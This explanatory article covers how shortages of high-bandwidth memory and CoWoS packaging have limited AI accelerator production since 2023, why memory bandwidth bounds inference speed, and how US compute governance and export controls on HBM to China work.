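# Memory and component shortages, the supply of AI accelerators, and compute governance

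## What an AI accelerator is made of, and how governments regulate computing power

An AI accelerator is a chip package for training and running artificial-intelligence models in data centres; Nvidia's H200 and Google's TPU are examples. The computing power such hardware provides is called "compute", and compute governance means regulating AI by tracking, restricting or allocating the hardware. Since 2023, shortages of a few components have limited how many accelerators the industry can build, first in the packaging that joins the pieces together and then in the memory inside the package. The memory shortage has also affected graphics cards, phones and laptops, because the same three companies make nearly all the memory for these products too. One of the three, SK Hynix of South Korea, said in October 2026 that it expected demand to exceed supply through 2030, according to TechRadar's *'Supply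 shortage to persist through 2030'. Memory crisis could last until 2030*.

Governments that want to influence who builds powerful AI have mostly regulated the hardware. The effects of their rules therefore depend partly on how much hardware exists and who can get it, and both now depend heavily on the supply of memory.

### The parts of an accelerator

Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes how the research group tracks the supply of an accelerator's three main components. The first is the logic die, the piece of silicon that does the calculations. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon design their own, and TSMC, a Taiwanese contract manufacturer, makes them on its most advanced production lines. The second is high-bandwidth memory, or HBM, which sits in several stacks next to the logic die, holds the model and feeds it to the die. The third is CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate),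 TSMC's packaging process for joining logic dies and HBM stacks on one silicon base. All three must be available at the same time, because a logic die cannot run a model without memory and has no socket for adding it later.

HBM is a form of DRAM, the fast working memory of almost every computer, which loses its contents when the power goes off. In a laptop or an ordinary server, DRAM chips of the current DDR5 type sit on modules some distance from the processor and reach it through a fairly narrow channel. Graphics cards use GDDR, a type of DRAM with very fast individual connections. Its chips sit on the board around the processor, each with a data path only 32 bits wide. (GDDR7 is the current generation.)

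HBM is fast because it has many data connections to the processor. An HBM3E stack has 1,024, and HBM4 doubles that to 2,048. An ordinary circuit board cannot fit that many wires in so little space, which is why HBM has so far needed a silicon base under it and why accelerators need CoWoS.

To build a stack, the manufacturer makes DRAM dies on a wafer, etches thousands of tiny holes into them, fills the holes with metal, grinds the dies thin, and bonds them on top of one another over a base die that handles traffic with the processor. The metal-filled holes, called through-silicon vias, carry data up and down the stack. Micron's *HBM3E product brief* lists stacks of 8 DRAM dies (24 GB) and 12 DRAM dies (36 GB), known in the trade as 8-high and 12-high. Both measure 11 by 11 millimetres and are 0.72 millimetres high. Both have more than 1.2 terabytes per second (TB/s) of memory bandwidth, the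 amount of data a processor can read from or write to its memory each second.

For a sense of how far this is from ordinary memory, Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, put an HBM4 stack next to a DDR5 module. The 48 GB stack moves about 1,638 gigabytes per second and draws 40 watts. The DDR5 module holds more, 64 GB, and draws only 12 watts, but it moves 51 gigabytes per second, about a thirty-second as much. The two Google engineers also list what each generation of HBM allows at most:

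| Generation | Introduced | Bandwidth per stack (GB/s) | Most dies per stack | Largest stack (GB) | Nvidia accelerator | Stacks on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM2E | 2019 | 461 | 12 | 24 | A100 | 5 |
| HBM3 | 2022 | 819 | 12 | 24 | H100 | 5 |
| HBM3E | 2023 | 1,254 | 16 | 48 | B100 | 8 |
| HBM4 | 2026 | 2,048 | 16 | 64 | R100 | 8 |

Products often stay below these limits. The H100's five stacks could in principle supply about 4.1 TB/s, but Nvidia specifies 3.35 TB/s for the chip.

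According to AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026), SK Hynix, Samsung and the American firm Micron produce 97% of HBM wafers, and HBM makes up half the production cost of an AI chip. These companies make the stacks in their own factories and ship them to the packaging site. HBM is a separate product until it is packaged, so a government can restrict its sale separately from that of accelerators.

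### Why memory limits speed

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To produce each token, the accelerator does calculations with the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training. There are far too many weights to store on the logic die, so the accelerator has to read them from HBM again for every token.

Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, distinguish this stage, called decode, from the earlier stage in which the model reads the user's prompt. The whole prompt is available at once, so the accelerator can load each weight once and use it on every token, and its speed is usually limited by arithmetic. Training is similar in this respect. In decode for a single user, the accelerator has to load each weight from memory again for every token, so the arithmetic units are idle most of the time.

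This gives a simple upper bound. For one user,

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ size of the weights

A model with 70 billion weights at one byte each takes up 70 GB, which fits in the 80 GB of memory on an H100. The H100 can read its memory at up to 3,350 GB per second, so one pass through the weights takes at least 70 ÷ 3,350 seconds, or about 21 milliseconds. Each token requires one pass, which limits a single response to about 48 tokens a second. Doubling the chip's arithmetic speed without changing its memory would not raise this limit.

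The full version of the bound also includes the key-value cache, where the model stores intermediate results for all the text so far. The cache grows as a conversation goes on, and the accelerator has to read it for each new token as well. Patel and Singh calculate that for Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama models the cache takes 1.3 GB at about 4,000 tokens of text and 42.9 GB at 128,000. In the example, the short conversation lowers the ceiling only from 48 tokens a second to 47. The long one would need 113 GB in all, more than an H100 holds.

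Real systems run below the bound, sometimes far below it, so 48 tokens a second should be read as a limit and not a forecast. Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, timed three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on four Nvidia chips, serving one user at a time. In the main test, a cheap L4 with 300 gigabytes per second of bandwidth reached about 81% of its theoretical speed, while the H100 reached 27%. Chen attributes the gap to the time the host computer takes to launch each of the many small operations in a step, a delay that takes up a larger share of the step on a faster chip. Recording the operations once and replaying them as a block made the H100 about 1.26 times faster and the L4 only 1.03 times faster, which supports the explanation, though even then the H100 reached only about a third of the bound. A 70 GB model would probably come closer, because each step moves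 much more data relative to the number of launches.

Companies that run models for the public get around much of this by batching, which means generating the next token for many users in the same pass. The accelerator reads the weights once and applies them to everyone in the batch. Each user's cache is separate, however, so for *n* users the bound on total output becomes

tokens per second ≤ *n* × bandwidth ÷ (weights + *n* × cache per user)

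In the H100 example, 70 GB of weights leave 10 GB free, enough for seven caches of 1.3 GB if nothing else needs space. Each pass then reads about 79 GB. Each user gets at most 42 tokens a second, slightly fewer than before, but the total rises from 48 to nearly 300. The memory is then full. With more capacity, the batch could grow until either the arithmetic or reading the caches became the limit. The amount of memory therefore matters as well as its speed, and a chip with less memory serves fewer people at once even if its processor is identical.

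Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their weights for any given token. Mixtral, an open model, has 46.7 billion parameters but uses only 12.9 billion for each token. For a single user, the bound depends on the smaller number, so the model runs faster than its total size would suggest. The accelerator must still hold all the experts in memory, though, and in a large batch it reads most of the weights because different users need different experts.

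The gap between arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth is old and has been growing. Ma and Patterson report that the 64-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's processors rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold. Chip designers have responded by putting more and faster high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on every accelerator.

### One supply of wafers

DDR5, GDDR and HBM are all made from DRAM dies on silicon wafers, mostly in factories owned by the same three companies. A wafer used for HBM can't also become laptop memory, and HBM yields fewer bits per wafer than DDR5 or GDDR.

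The usual estimate, which comes from Micron, is that HBM takes about three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary DRAM. In Micron's *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025), chief executive Sanjay Mehrotra cited a "3-to-1 trade ratio with DDR5" and said that the ratio rises with each generation of HBM. Otto (2026) reports in *Micron* that the company's head of operations, Manish Bhatia, put it at more than three in May 2026. Micron makes both products and is in a good position to know the ratio, but it also gains when investors believe that the shortage will last. Three is best taken as a rough figure for recent generations, since the ratio surely varies between manufacturers and generations.

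There are good physical reasons for a ratio well above one. The vertical connections and the wide interface take up area on each die that could otherwise hold data. Stacking then adds losses of its own, since one bad die or one bad bond can ruin all the others in the stack. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each layer goes on successfully 99% of the time. About 92% of 8-high stacks would then work, 89% of 12-high stacks and 85% of 16-high stacks. Ma and Patterson similarly put the rising price of HBM down to the difficulty of making taller stacks from denser dies. By their figures, a gigabyte of HBM cost 1.35 times as much in 2025 as in 2023, while the cost of a gigabyte of ordinary DDR4 fell by nearly half between 2022 and 2025. (In 2026 the price of all kinds of memory shot up.)

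Making HBM leaves less memory for other buyers because each bit takes three times as much wafer capacity as a bit of DDR5. If a manufacturer moves 10% of its wafers from DDR5 to HBM, it loses 10% of its original output of bits and gets back a third of that as HBM, so total output falls by almost 7%. An accelerator with eight 36 GB stacks carries 288 GB of HBM. The same wafer capacity could have made 864 GB of DDR5, enough for 54 laptops with 16 GB each.

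The memory makers favour HBM over other DRAM because its buyers pay more. *The United States' Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that all three firms acknowledge favouring HBM in their corporate strategies, and that together they control 95% of the world's memory supply. Micron had told investors in earlier earnings remarks that the growth of HBM and its trade ratio were constraining the supply of other DRAM. GDDR is among the products in shorter supply as a result, even though no graphics card on the market competes with accelerators for HBM.

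### Why a new memory factory takes years

The obvious remedy is to build more factories. Global Times' *AI memory crunch has a surprisingly simple fix*, from Chinese state media, says a modern wafer plant takes three to five years to build, and the manufacturers' own schedules are roughly consistent with that. Micron said in December 2025 that its first factory in Idaho would produce its first wafers in mid-2027. It planned to start building a second one there in 2026 and have it operating by the end of 2028. It also planned to break ground in New York in early 2026, but that site would supply memory only from 2030.

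Much of that time goes into the cleanroom, the sealed hall where production happens. It needs filtered air, a stable temperature, and supplies of power, gases and very pure water before anyone can install the machines. Mehrotra told investors that lead times for cleanrooms were getting longer in every region. After a cleanroom opens, the company still has to install and tune its equipment and raise the share of working dies before it can produce at large scale. Customers also have to test the memory before they will build it into their products. Small changes are slow too. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Inside SK hynix's $655 million chip test bed* reports that evaluating a single new material typically takes six months to two years, according to an executive at TES, a South Korean equipment maker.

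Money can speed up the construction of memory factories a little. SK Hynix has brought forward the first cleanroom of its new DRAM factory in Yongin, South Korea, by three months, to February 2027, and the building is about 89% complete. But Wang (2026), in *Samsung, SK Hynix say memory crunch could drag on for years*, reports that Samsung and SK Hynix both expect the shortage to last until 2030 despite their rising investment, partly because increasingly complex manufacturing slows the arrival of new capacity.

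Manufacturers can add capacity more quickly by converting existing production lines. Global Times describes Samsung's plan to raise monthly output at its second plant in Xi'an from about 10,000 wafers to 50,000 within a year by moving older lines to a newer process and adding equipment. Those lines make flash memory for storage, so the plan doesn't directly increase the supply of HBM, but its schedule shows how much faster a company can expand production when the cleanroom is already built. Conversion can raise output only as far as the building allows. Converting a DRAM line to HBM also reduces the supply of ordinary DRAM at the ratio described above.

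Most forecasts of how long the shortage will last come from companies that profit from it, so they deserve some suspicion. TechRadar makes this point about SK Hynix. Construction dates are harder to dispute, and a plant not under construction by late 2026 is unlikely to produce much memory before about 2030, whatever happens to demand.

### Why governments regulate AI through hardware

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) presents the standard case for compute governance. Building an AI model takes data, algorithms, compute and skilled people. Anyone can copy a dataset or a published algorithm at almost no cost, and no government can reliably recall the copies. Chips, by contrast, are physical objects, and two people cannot use the same capacity at the same time.

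Sastry and colleagues name four properties that follow from this or add to it. Large AI projects are detectable because they need thousands of accelerators in buildings that draw a great deal of power, and only about 140 data centres of the size that trained GPT-4 existed in 2023. Hardware is excludable, since whoever holds a chip can refuse access to it. It is also quantifiable, because inspectors can count chips and look up their specifications, whereas they can't measure talent this way. Finally, very few companies make it. TSMC manufactures the large majority of advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. Nvidia had more than 90% of the market for data-centre GPUs when the paper came out. Memory production is also concentrated, with three firms accounting for 97% of HBM.

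These properties, the argument goes, let a government do three things. It can see who can train large models, for example by requiring cloud companies to report big training runs. It can change who gets compute, by subsidising university researchers or blocking exports to a rival. And it can enforce rules by denying hardware to those who break them. Export controls and subsidies already exist, but many of the other ideas, such as an international registry of chips, are proposals.

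The same paper acknowledges weaknesses in this approach. A regulator can know where a data centre is without knowing what is running inside it, and finding out could expose private or commercial information. Whoever controls the allocation of compute can also abuse that power. Probably the most serious problem is that hardware may not remain a good proxy for capability. Better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips, and some dangerous models, such as those in biology, may need little compute. Tight controls also give a country that is cut off a reason to smuggle chips or build its own industry. Sastry and colleagues recommend leaving small-scale computing unregulated and periodically reviewing the list of controlled hardware.

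They also observe that the supply of AI chips is inelastic, meaning that production can't rise quickly when demand does. This mostly helps regulators, since a country cut off from the existing suppliers can't soon replace them. The drawback became obvious only with the shortage. The existing suppliers can't quickly make more chips either, so every accelerator that goes to one buyer leaves another waiting.

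Any rule that treats powerful chips differently needs a way of measuring power. The United States uses total processing performance, or TPP. The text is in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025); the bureau, BIS for short, is the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls. The formula is

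TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

added up over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the highest theoretical number of multiply-and-add steps the chip can perform in a second, in trillions. The factor of 2 is there because the industry counts each such step as two operations, and the bit length is the size of the numbers going into the multiplication. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 300 × 16 = 4,800. One that performs 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers has the same TPP. Where a chip handles several bit lengths, the exporter uses whichever gives the highest result, and may not count the extra speed that some chips gain by skipping zeros.

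A data-centre chip falls into the most tightly controlled category if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its "performance density" is at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's advanced logic dies in square millimetres, so a chip with a TPP of 1,600 meets the second test if those dies total no more than about 270 square millimetres. Without this test, a buyer could assemble the same computing power from a larger number of small chips.

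The formula does not include memory, although BIS controls separate HBM stacks under another line of the same entry. Two chips with a TPP of 4,800 and enough memory for the 70 GB model are equally powerful under this measure, even if one has the H100's bandwidth and the other has half of it. For a single user, the first could generate up to 48 tokens a second and the second up to 24.

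## How the limit on accelerator production moved from packaging to memory, 2023 to 2025

An accelerator needs all its parts at once, so the scarcest part determines how many a company can build. For any month,

accelerators = the smallest of
(logic dies ÷ dies per accelerator),
(packaging wafers ÷ wafers per accelerator),
(HBM stacks ÷ stacks per accelerator)

The middle term is measured in wafers because TSMC does CoWoS packaging on 300-millimetre wafers that each hold many packages. In an example with invented round numbers, sixteen accelerators, each with two logic dies and eight HBM stacks, fit on one packaging wafer.

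| Component | Monthly supply | Needed per accelerator | Accelerators possible | After packaging doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic dies | 300,000 | 2 | 150,000 | 150,000 |
| Packaging wafers | 5,000 | 1/16 | 80,000 | 160,000 |
| HBM stacks | 800,000 | 8 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| **Output** | | | **80,000** | **100,000** |

At first, packaging limits production, and 160,000 HBM stacks are left over every month. Doubling packaging capacity raises output by only a quarter, because memory then becomes the limit. After that, more packaging capacity does not raise output, but 10% more HBM adds 10,000 accelerators a month. A government that subsidised packaging plants at this point would get no extra accelerators until the memory supply grew.

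The limit can also move when supply stays the same but the design changes. Suppose the previous model used five stacks instead of eight. The same memory would have been enough for 160,000 of them, and logic would have been the limit after the packaging expansion, at 150,000. Switching to the eight-stack model cuts output by a third. (Designers can also go the other way and use fewer or shorter stacks.)

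In practice, companies stockpile parts, so one month's output can exceed what that month's deliveries would allow. Each designer also has its own contracts, so two designers can be short of different parts. 聯合新聞網's *TrendForce：AI 競爭成供應鏈軍備賽 先進封裝、3nm 製程同步緊缺* reports an example from the Taiwanese market-research firm TrendForce. Nvidia anticipated the shortage and booked logic wafers, packaging, HBM and even glass-fibre cloth early. Google and others did not secure some key parts in time, and the resulting mismatch in their supply of parts held back their growth.

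### From packaging to memory

Packaging ran short first. At the end of 2023, TSMC could process about 13,000 to 16,000 CoWoS wafers a month, according to industry estimates collected by Epoch AI; TSMC does not publish the number. Capacity rose to between 35,000 and 40,000 by the end of 2024 and between 65,000 and 75,000 by the end of 2025, but demand exceeded it for most of that time. On its October 2024 earnings call, TSMC told investors that it would double capacity in both 2024 and 2025 and that demand would still exceed supply, according to a report in TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #CoWoS*.

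Epoch AI estimates that four American designers, Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, used 98% of CoWoS capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025. Their share then fell to between 83% and 86% for the rest of 2025 as new capacity opened. Meanwhile, the share of the world's HBM supply that they bought rose from roughly two-thirds through 2024 to about 85% in the first quarter of 2025 and 97% in the last.

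Much of this came from a change in design. Nvidia's H100 carries 80 GB of HBM and its H200 carries 141 GB. The B300, from the Blackwell generation that took over during 2025, carries 288 GB, 3.6 times as much as the H100. Nvidia's spending on HBM nearly tripled between 2024 and 2025, from $8.4 billion to $24.3 billion, while the whole market roughly doubled, from $18 billion to $35 billion. Nvidia's share of the market therefore rose from 46% to 69%. The other three designers' combined share stayed at about a fifth, so Nvidia accounted for nearly all of the four designers' gain in share.

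Epoch AI finds that in 2025 the four accelerator designers used over 90% of CoWoS capacity and over 90% of HBM by value, but only about 12% of advanced logic wafers. "Advanced" here means 3 nm and 5 nm, the trade names of a newer and an older generation of manufacturing process. Most of the other advanced wafers went into phones, PCs and networking equipment. Apple alone probably used more 3 nm wafers than all four designers combined.

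The four designers' spending on components more than doubled:

| Component | 2024 ($ billion) | 2025 ($ billion) | Increase ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 12.1 | 31.5 | 19.4 |
| CoWoS packaging | 4.0 | 8.3 | 4.3 |
| Logic dies | 3.1 | 7.0 | 3.9 |
| Other parts | 2.8 | 5.3 | 2.5 |
| **Total** | **22.0** | **52.1** | **30.1** |

Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52% of component spending in the first quarter of 2024 to 63% in the last quarter of 2025. Packaging fell from 19% to 15%, and logic stayed near 13% or 14%. The spending totals cover only the accelerators, not the servers, networking, cooling and buildings around them.

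### How Epoch AI makes the estimates

The four designers don't publish how much of each component they use, so Epoch AI estimates this from sales. It divides revenue by estimated prices to get the number of each accelerator sold in a quarter. It then shifts these numbers back in time, because components are installed before an accelerator is sold. For packaging and HBM, it assumes a gap of about eight weeks and assigns two-thirds of each quarter's demand to the quarter before. Finally, it adds accelerators that companies had built but not sold, including about 700,000 H200s that Nvidia held at the end of 2025, according to Reuters.

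The next step turns accelerators into components. For memory the formula is

HBM spending = accelerators × gigabytes each × price per gigabyte ÷ packaging yield

The yield is the share of packages that work, and it affects how much memory is needed because the memory in a failed package is lost. At an assumed $14 per gigabyte and a 95% yield, producing 100,000 working B300s would take about $424 million of HBM.

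Epoch AI then divides the result by total supply, which it also has to estimate. For HBM, it divides one manufacturer's HBM revenue by that manufacturer's market share. For CoWoS, it draws a straight line between the year-end capacity figures. For logic, it divides TSMC's revenue from each process by an estimated price per wafer. For example, $8.01 billion of 3 nm revenue in the last quarter of 2025, at $20,000 a wafer, gives about 400,000 wafers. It then scales the count up because TSMC has only about 90% of the world's advanced capacity.

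Most of these inputs are uncertain, so Epoch AI runs the calculation 10,000 times with values drawn at random from plausible ranges. The annual results are fairly close to outside estimates. TrendForce estimated Nvidia's share of HBM spending in 2025 at 68%, and Epoch AI estimated it at 69%. JP Morgan estimated that Nvidia used 192,000 CoWoS wafers in 2024, and Epoch AI estimated 187,000. The estimates for Google in 2025 differ more, with 96,000 wafers from JP Morgan and 81,000 from Epoch AI, though JP Morgan's number may include accelerators for other companies.

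Epoch AI's detailed model gives 87% of CoWoS, 90% of HBM and 10% of advanced logic for 2025, slightly below its headline shares. The two calculations use different time lags, so they compare demand with slightly different periods of supply. The difference of a few percentage points barely affects the contrast between about 90% for packaging and memory and about 10% for logic.

The quarterly figures are less reliable than the annual totals, and Epoch AI recommends trusting the annual totals where a single quarter looks surprising. The two most striking quarterly figures are among the least reliable. The 99% for packaging in early 2025 is sensitive to small errors in timing, and if TSMC's new capacity arrived unevenly, the straight-line assumption puts the easing in the wrong quarter. The 97% for memory in late 2025 depends on how much of Nvidia's year-end inventory the model assigns to that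 quarter. Nvidia's fiscal year ended almost four weeks into January, so some of that memory probably belongs to 2026.

The rise in memory's share of spending is more certain. If only the cost of memory is uncertain, the share was 48–56% at the start of 2024 and 60–67% at the end of 2025. If the cost estimates for every component are wrong in the least favourable direction, the ranges widen to 42–62% and 54–73%, which overlap. But the rise disappears only if the errors were large and in opposite directions in the two quarters.

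### Does a high share mean a shortage?

Epoch AI concludes from the shares that packaging and memory, not logic, were the main limits on production in 2025. This is probably right, but the shares alone are weak evidence for it.

HBM has almost no use outside AI, so AI companies would buy nearly all the HBM sold even in a glut. Epoch AI's measure also counts supply as HBM makers' revenue, so it would leave out unsold memory. The packaging figure is more informative because it compares use with capacity. When the four designers' share of CoWoS fell to 84%, some of the remaining 16% may have been idle, although other customers certainly used part of it.

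A buyer's share can also rise because another buyer leaves. Between the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025, the four designers' share of HBM rose by about 20 percentage points, although their spending grew only from about $4.9 billion to $5.6 billion. Everyone else's purchases fell from $2.65 billion to $0.94 billion, largely because new US export limits had closed the Chinese market. If the others had kept buying as before, the four would have had about 68%. The later rise in their share came with much higher spending by the four, which reached almost $11 billion in the last quarter of 2025, nearly twice as much as at the start of the year.

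TSMC's advanced lines were heavily used throughout, so the low share for logic does not show that logic was plentiful. As Epoch AI argues in *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), accelerator designers could get more wafers by outbidding phone and PC companies, without waiting for a new factory. For HBM and packaging, there were almost no other buyers left to outbid.

The behavior of buyers and sellers is better evidence of a memory shortage. SK Hynix and Micron had sold out their HBM for 2025, and by May 2026 Samsung had effectively sold out too. This doesn't show which component was in shortest supply, since TSMC's chief executive was also describing CoWoS as sold out into 2026. Epoch AI reports that major customers offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, including the lithography machines. These offers are stronger evidence, because companies seldom offer to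 finance a supplier's factory if they can get the part some other way.

Prices also suggest that memory had become the limit, though part of the rise in HBM prices that Ma and Patterson found reflects more difficult manufacturing. Profit margins are harder to explain by production costs. On TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei said he was jealous of a memory company's 86% gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, when TSMC's was 67.7%. This comparison is limited as evidence about 2025 because it dates from mid-2026, when all memory had become expensive, and because TSMC deliberately charges less than it could. Wei said that customers could not survive sudden price increases of four or five times. TSMC's lower margin therefore doesn't mean that its wafers or packaging were easy to get.

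Lead times are the weakest of these signals. Nvidia told investors it was building up inventory and ordering early to secure components with long lead times, but it did not name HBM. By January 2026 it held $21.4 billion of inventory, including $3.8 billion of raw materials. Epoch AI assumes that about half of the raw materials for data-centre chips was HBM. Companies stockpile when they expect a part to run short, but stockpiling also raises measured demand. Some of the 97% may therefore reflect Nvidia stockpiling against a shortage that its own orders made worse.

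By the second half of 2025, memory was probably a slightly tighter limit than packaging, though perhaps not for every product. Industry reports from mid-2025 described unsold stock in CoWoS-S, the older version of TSMC's packaging process, while the newer CoWoS-L, which Blackwell needs, remained in short supply.

### How far packaging eased in 2026

In June 2025, the Taiwanese technology publication DIGITIMES considered a packaging shortage in 2026 fairly unlikely. It expected TSMC's capacity to reach 88,000 CoWoS wafers a month by the end of 2026 and US export restrictions to reduce accelerator sales to China. TSMC has since built more than that. Business Standard's *After memory, AI drives up chip costs* cites industry estimates of over 106,000 wafers a month in 2026, and Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia, Chipmakers Face Higher Costs* cites a Taiwanese newspaper's figure of over 130,000. Packaging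 remained in short supply despite the extra capacity, so DIGITIMES's larger mistake was underestimating demand.

The gap between CoWoS supply and demand apparently narrowed. TrendForce News' *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026) reports an estimate by institutional investors that supply fell about 20% short of demand in June and would be about 10% short by the end of the year. According to TrendForce News, a TSMC executive said in August that the company had nearly doubled its capacity every year for three years and was "getting very close" to meeting demand.

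In July Wei sounded much less relaxed. He told analysts that packaging was so tight that "it limits my customers' growth", and he welcomed Intel's competing process, EMIB-T. He has a reason to want competitors in packaging, because more packaging lets TSMC sell more logic wafers, which bring in most of its revenue. But the company had little to gain from exaggerating its own failure to deliver. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) still reported a shortage in September. In October the press reported that TSMC was considering raising CoWoS prices by up to 20%, which TSMC has not confirmed. At its earnings call that month, the company promised enough capacity to meet demand, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*.

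The large increase in packaging capacity has brought little relief, partly because packages are getting bigger. 周 reports in *台積電法說四大焦點 穩定軍心* that TSMC now mass-produces packages 5.5 times the area that a lithography machine can expose at once, and is developing versions of 9 and 14 times. The largest, planned for 2028, would hold up to 20 HBM stacks. A wafer holds at most about 61% as many packages at 9 times as at 5.5, so TSMC would need over 60% more wafers to make the same number of accelerators. Server processors have also started to compete for the same packaging lines.

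Packaging is the component TSMC has expanded fastest, and it takes a modest part of the company's budget. Packaging, testing, mask-making and some smaller items together account for 10% to 20% of the $60–64 billion TSMC plans to invest in 2026. But Business Standard reports that some machines now take as long as eight months to arrive, up from three to six. TrendForce expects the worst of the packaging shortage to ease slightly in 2027, when TSMC plans to expand its CoWoS capacity by more than 60%.

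Memory has no comparable relief in sight. TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3*, from a semiconductor advisory firm, argues that accelerators did not become easier to obtain in early 2026 as packaging eased, because the limit had moved to HBM. Its further claim, that the real scarcity is in places on Nvidia's list of approved suppliers, is less convincing. Nvidia approved all three HBM manufacturers for its next generation in June 2026, and approval determines how they divide the orders but does not add to the supply of memory when all three have sold out.

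### Is 3 nm logic next?

Logic was easy to obtain in 2025, partly because most accelerators used the older 5 nm generation. In 2026 Nvidia's Rubin, Google's newest TPUs, Amazon's Trainium3 and AMD's MI350 series all use the 3 nm process, which phone makers also use for their best processors. Samsung and Intel are behind TSMC in this generation, and designers commit to a process one to three years ahead, so TSMC is the only supplier for now.

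The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* reports estimates from the research firm SemiAnalysis that AI accounts for just under 60% of 3 nm output in 2026 and will account for 86% in 2027. The change from Epoch AI's 12% is large, although the figures are not directly comparable because Epoch AI's also covers 5 nm and counts only four companies' accelerators. SemiAnalysis also expected use of the 3 nm lines to exceed 100% of their nominal capacity in the second half of 2026, with TSMC moving some production steps to other factories.

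TSMC's statements are consistent with a serious shortage. In January, Wei said on the *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that cloud companies had told him TSMC's silicon was their bottleneck. He was answering a question about electricity, so he was ranking logic ahead of power as a constraint, and his answer is little evidence about memory. In July an analyst suggested that demand for 3 nm and newer processes might be 30% to 50% above what TSMC could supply. Wei would not give a number but called the gap "very big", and he broke off when he seemed about to compare it with memory.

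For now, AI could still take some 3 nm wafers from the phone industry. SemiAnalysis calculates that moving a quarter of the 3 nm wafers for smartphones to AI would be enough for about 700,000 more Rubin accelerators, or 1.5 million more of Google's TPU v7. It expects some of this to happen because expensive memory is pushing up phone prices and reducing sales. Fewer wafers may become available than the calculation implies. Wei said in January that TSMC mostly supplies high-end phones, whose buyers care less about the price of memory. Wafers that have already moved to AI also can't be moved again. If AI takes 86% of 3 nm output in 2027, accelerator designers will have few other customers left to outbid, and logic will be in much the same position as HBM was in 2025.

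TSMC's output of 3 nm wafers is growing slowly. Sohail (2026), in *TSMC's 3nm Wafer Supply Remains Constrained For AI Customers*, puts it at up to 175,000 a month in June, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of about 133,000 a month for late 2025. TSMC is converting 5 nm equipment to 3 nm and building new 3 nm factories in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan. 张, in *台积电法说会*, reports that the Arizona plant should start volume production in the third quarter of 2027, earlier than planned, and that another factory in Tainan should follow in the first half of 2028.

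Logic would replace memory as the limit only if its supply grew more slowly than memory's, relative to what each accelerator needs. The extra Rubin accelerators in SemiAnalysis's calculation would all need HBM, and HBM makers have none to spare. A logic shortage in 2027 would therefore most likely add to the memory shortage, and designers would have to secure both.

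## US limits on memory sales to China, December 2024 onward

The export limits that pushed Chinese buyers out of the HBM market in early 2025 took legal effect on 2 December 2024. Before then, American rules stopped Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's best accelerators but put no general limit on HBM, so a Chinese designer could import the memory and package it with its own processor. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) legally barred this. BIS reasoned that China's advanced accelerators relied on imported HBM, and that restricting it would slow the growth of a domestic industry.

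HBM is easier to restrict than logic dies because it reaches the packaging site as a finished product from one of three companies. Logic dies are harder to cut off because SMIC, China's leading chip foundry, can make them, though with poor yields. A limit on sales of finished accelerators doesn't cover the ones China assembles itself.

### What the rule covers

The rule applies to memory with a "memory bandwidth density" (the bandwidth of a stack or package divided by its area) above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. Micron's HBM3E stack, with a bandwidth of 1,200 gigabytes per second and an area of 121 square millimetres, has a density of about 10. The older HBM2E would have a density of about 3.8 with the same area. According to BIS, every HBM stack in production in 2024 exceeded the limit, while ordinary DRAM does not. BIS chose density over plain bandwidth because a designer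 could otherwise avoid the limit by using more, smaller stacks at little extra cost.

Most HBM comes from Samsung and SK Hynix, so a rule covering only American goods would have achieved little. BIS instead relied on a "foreign direct product rule", under which the United States claims authority over goods that foreign companies make with American technology, software or tools, if the goods are going to particular destinations or buyers. The law firm Covington's summary, *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024), explains that HBM stacks made abroad now fall under one of these rules. Since BIS presumes that almost every chip factory contains some American equipment, a Samsung stack made in South Korea needs an American licence before it can go to a buyer in China or to a Chinese company's subsidiary in a third country. BIS normally refuses licences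 for Chinese companies and normally grants them for foreign companies' operations in China.

A narrow exception covers stacks with a memory bandwidth density below 3.3 gigabytes per second per square millimeter, so that American and allied companies can keep using packaging plants in China. The chip's designer must buy the memory directly, and the seller must ship it straight to the plant. If an outside company does the packaging, the exporter must count the stacks that come back inside finished chips. If that count differs from the number shipped by more than 1%, the exporter must stop shipments until it can explain the discrepancy. If it can't, it must report the discrepancy to BIS within 60 days of finding it.

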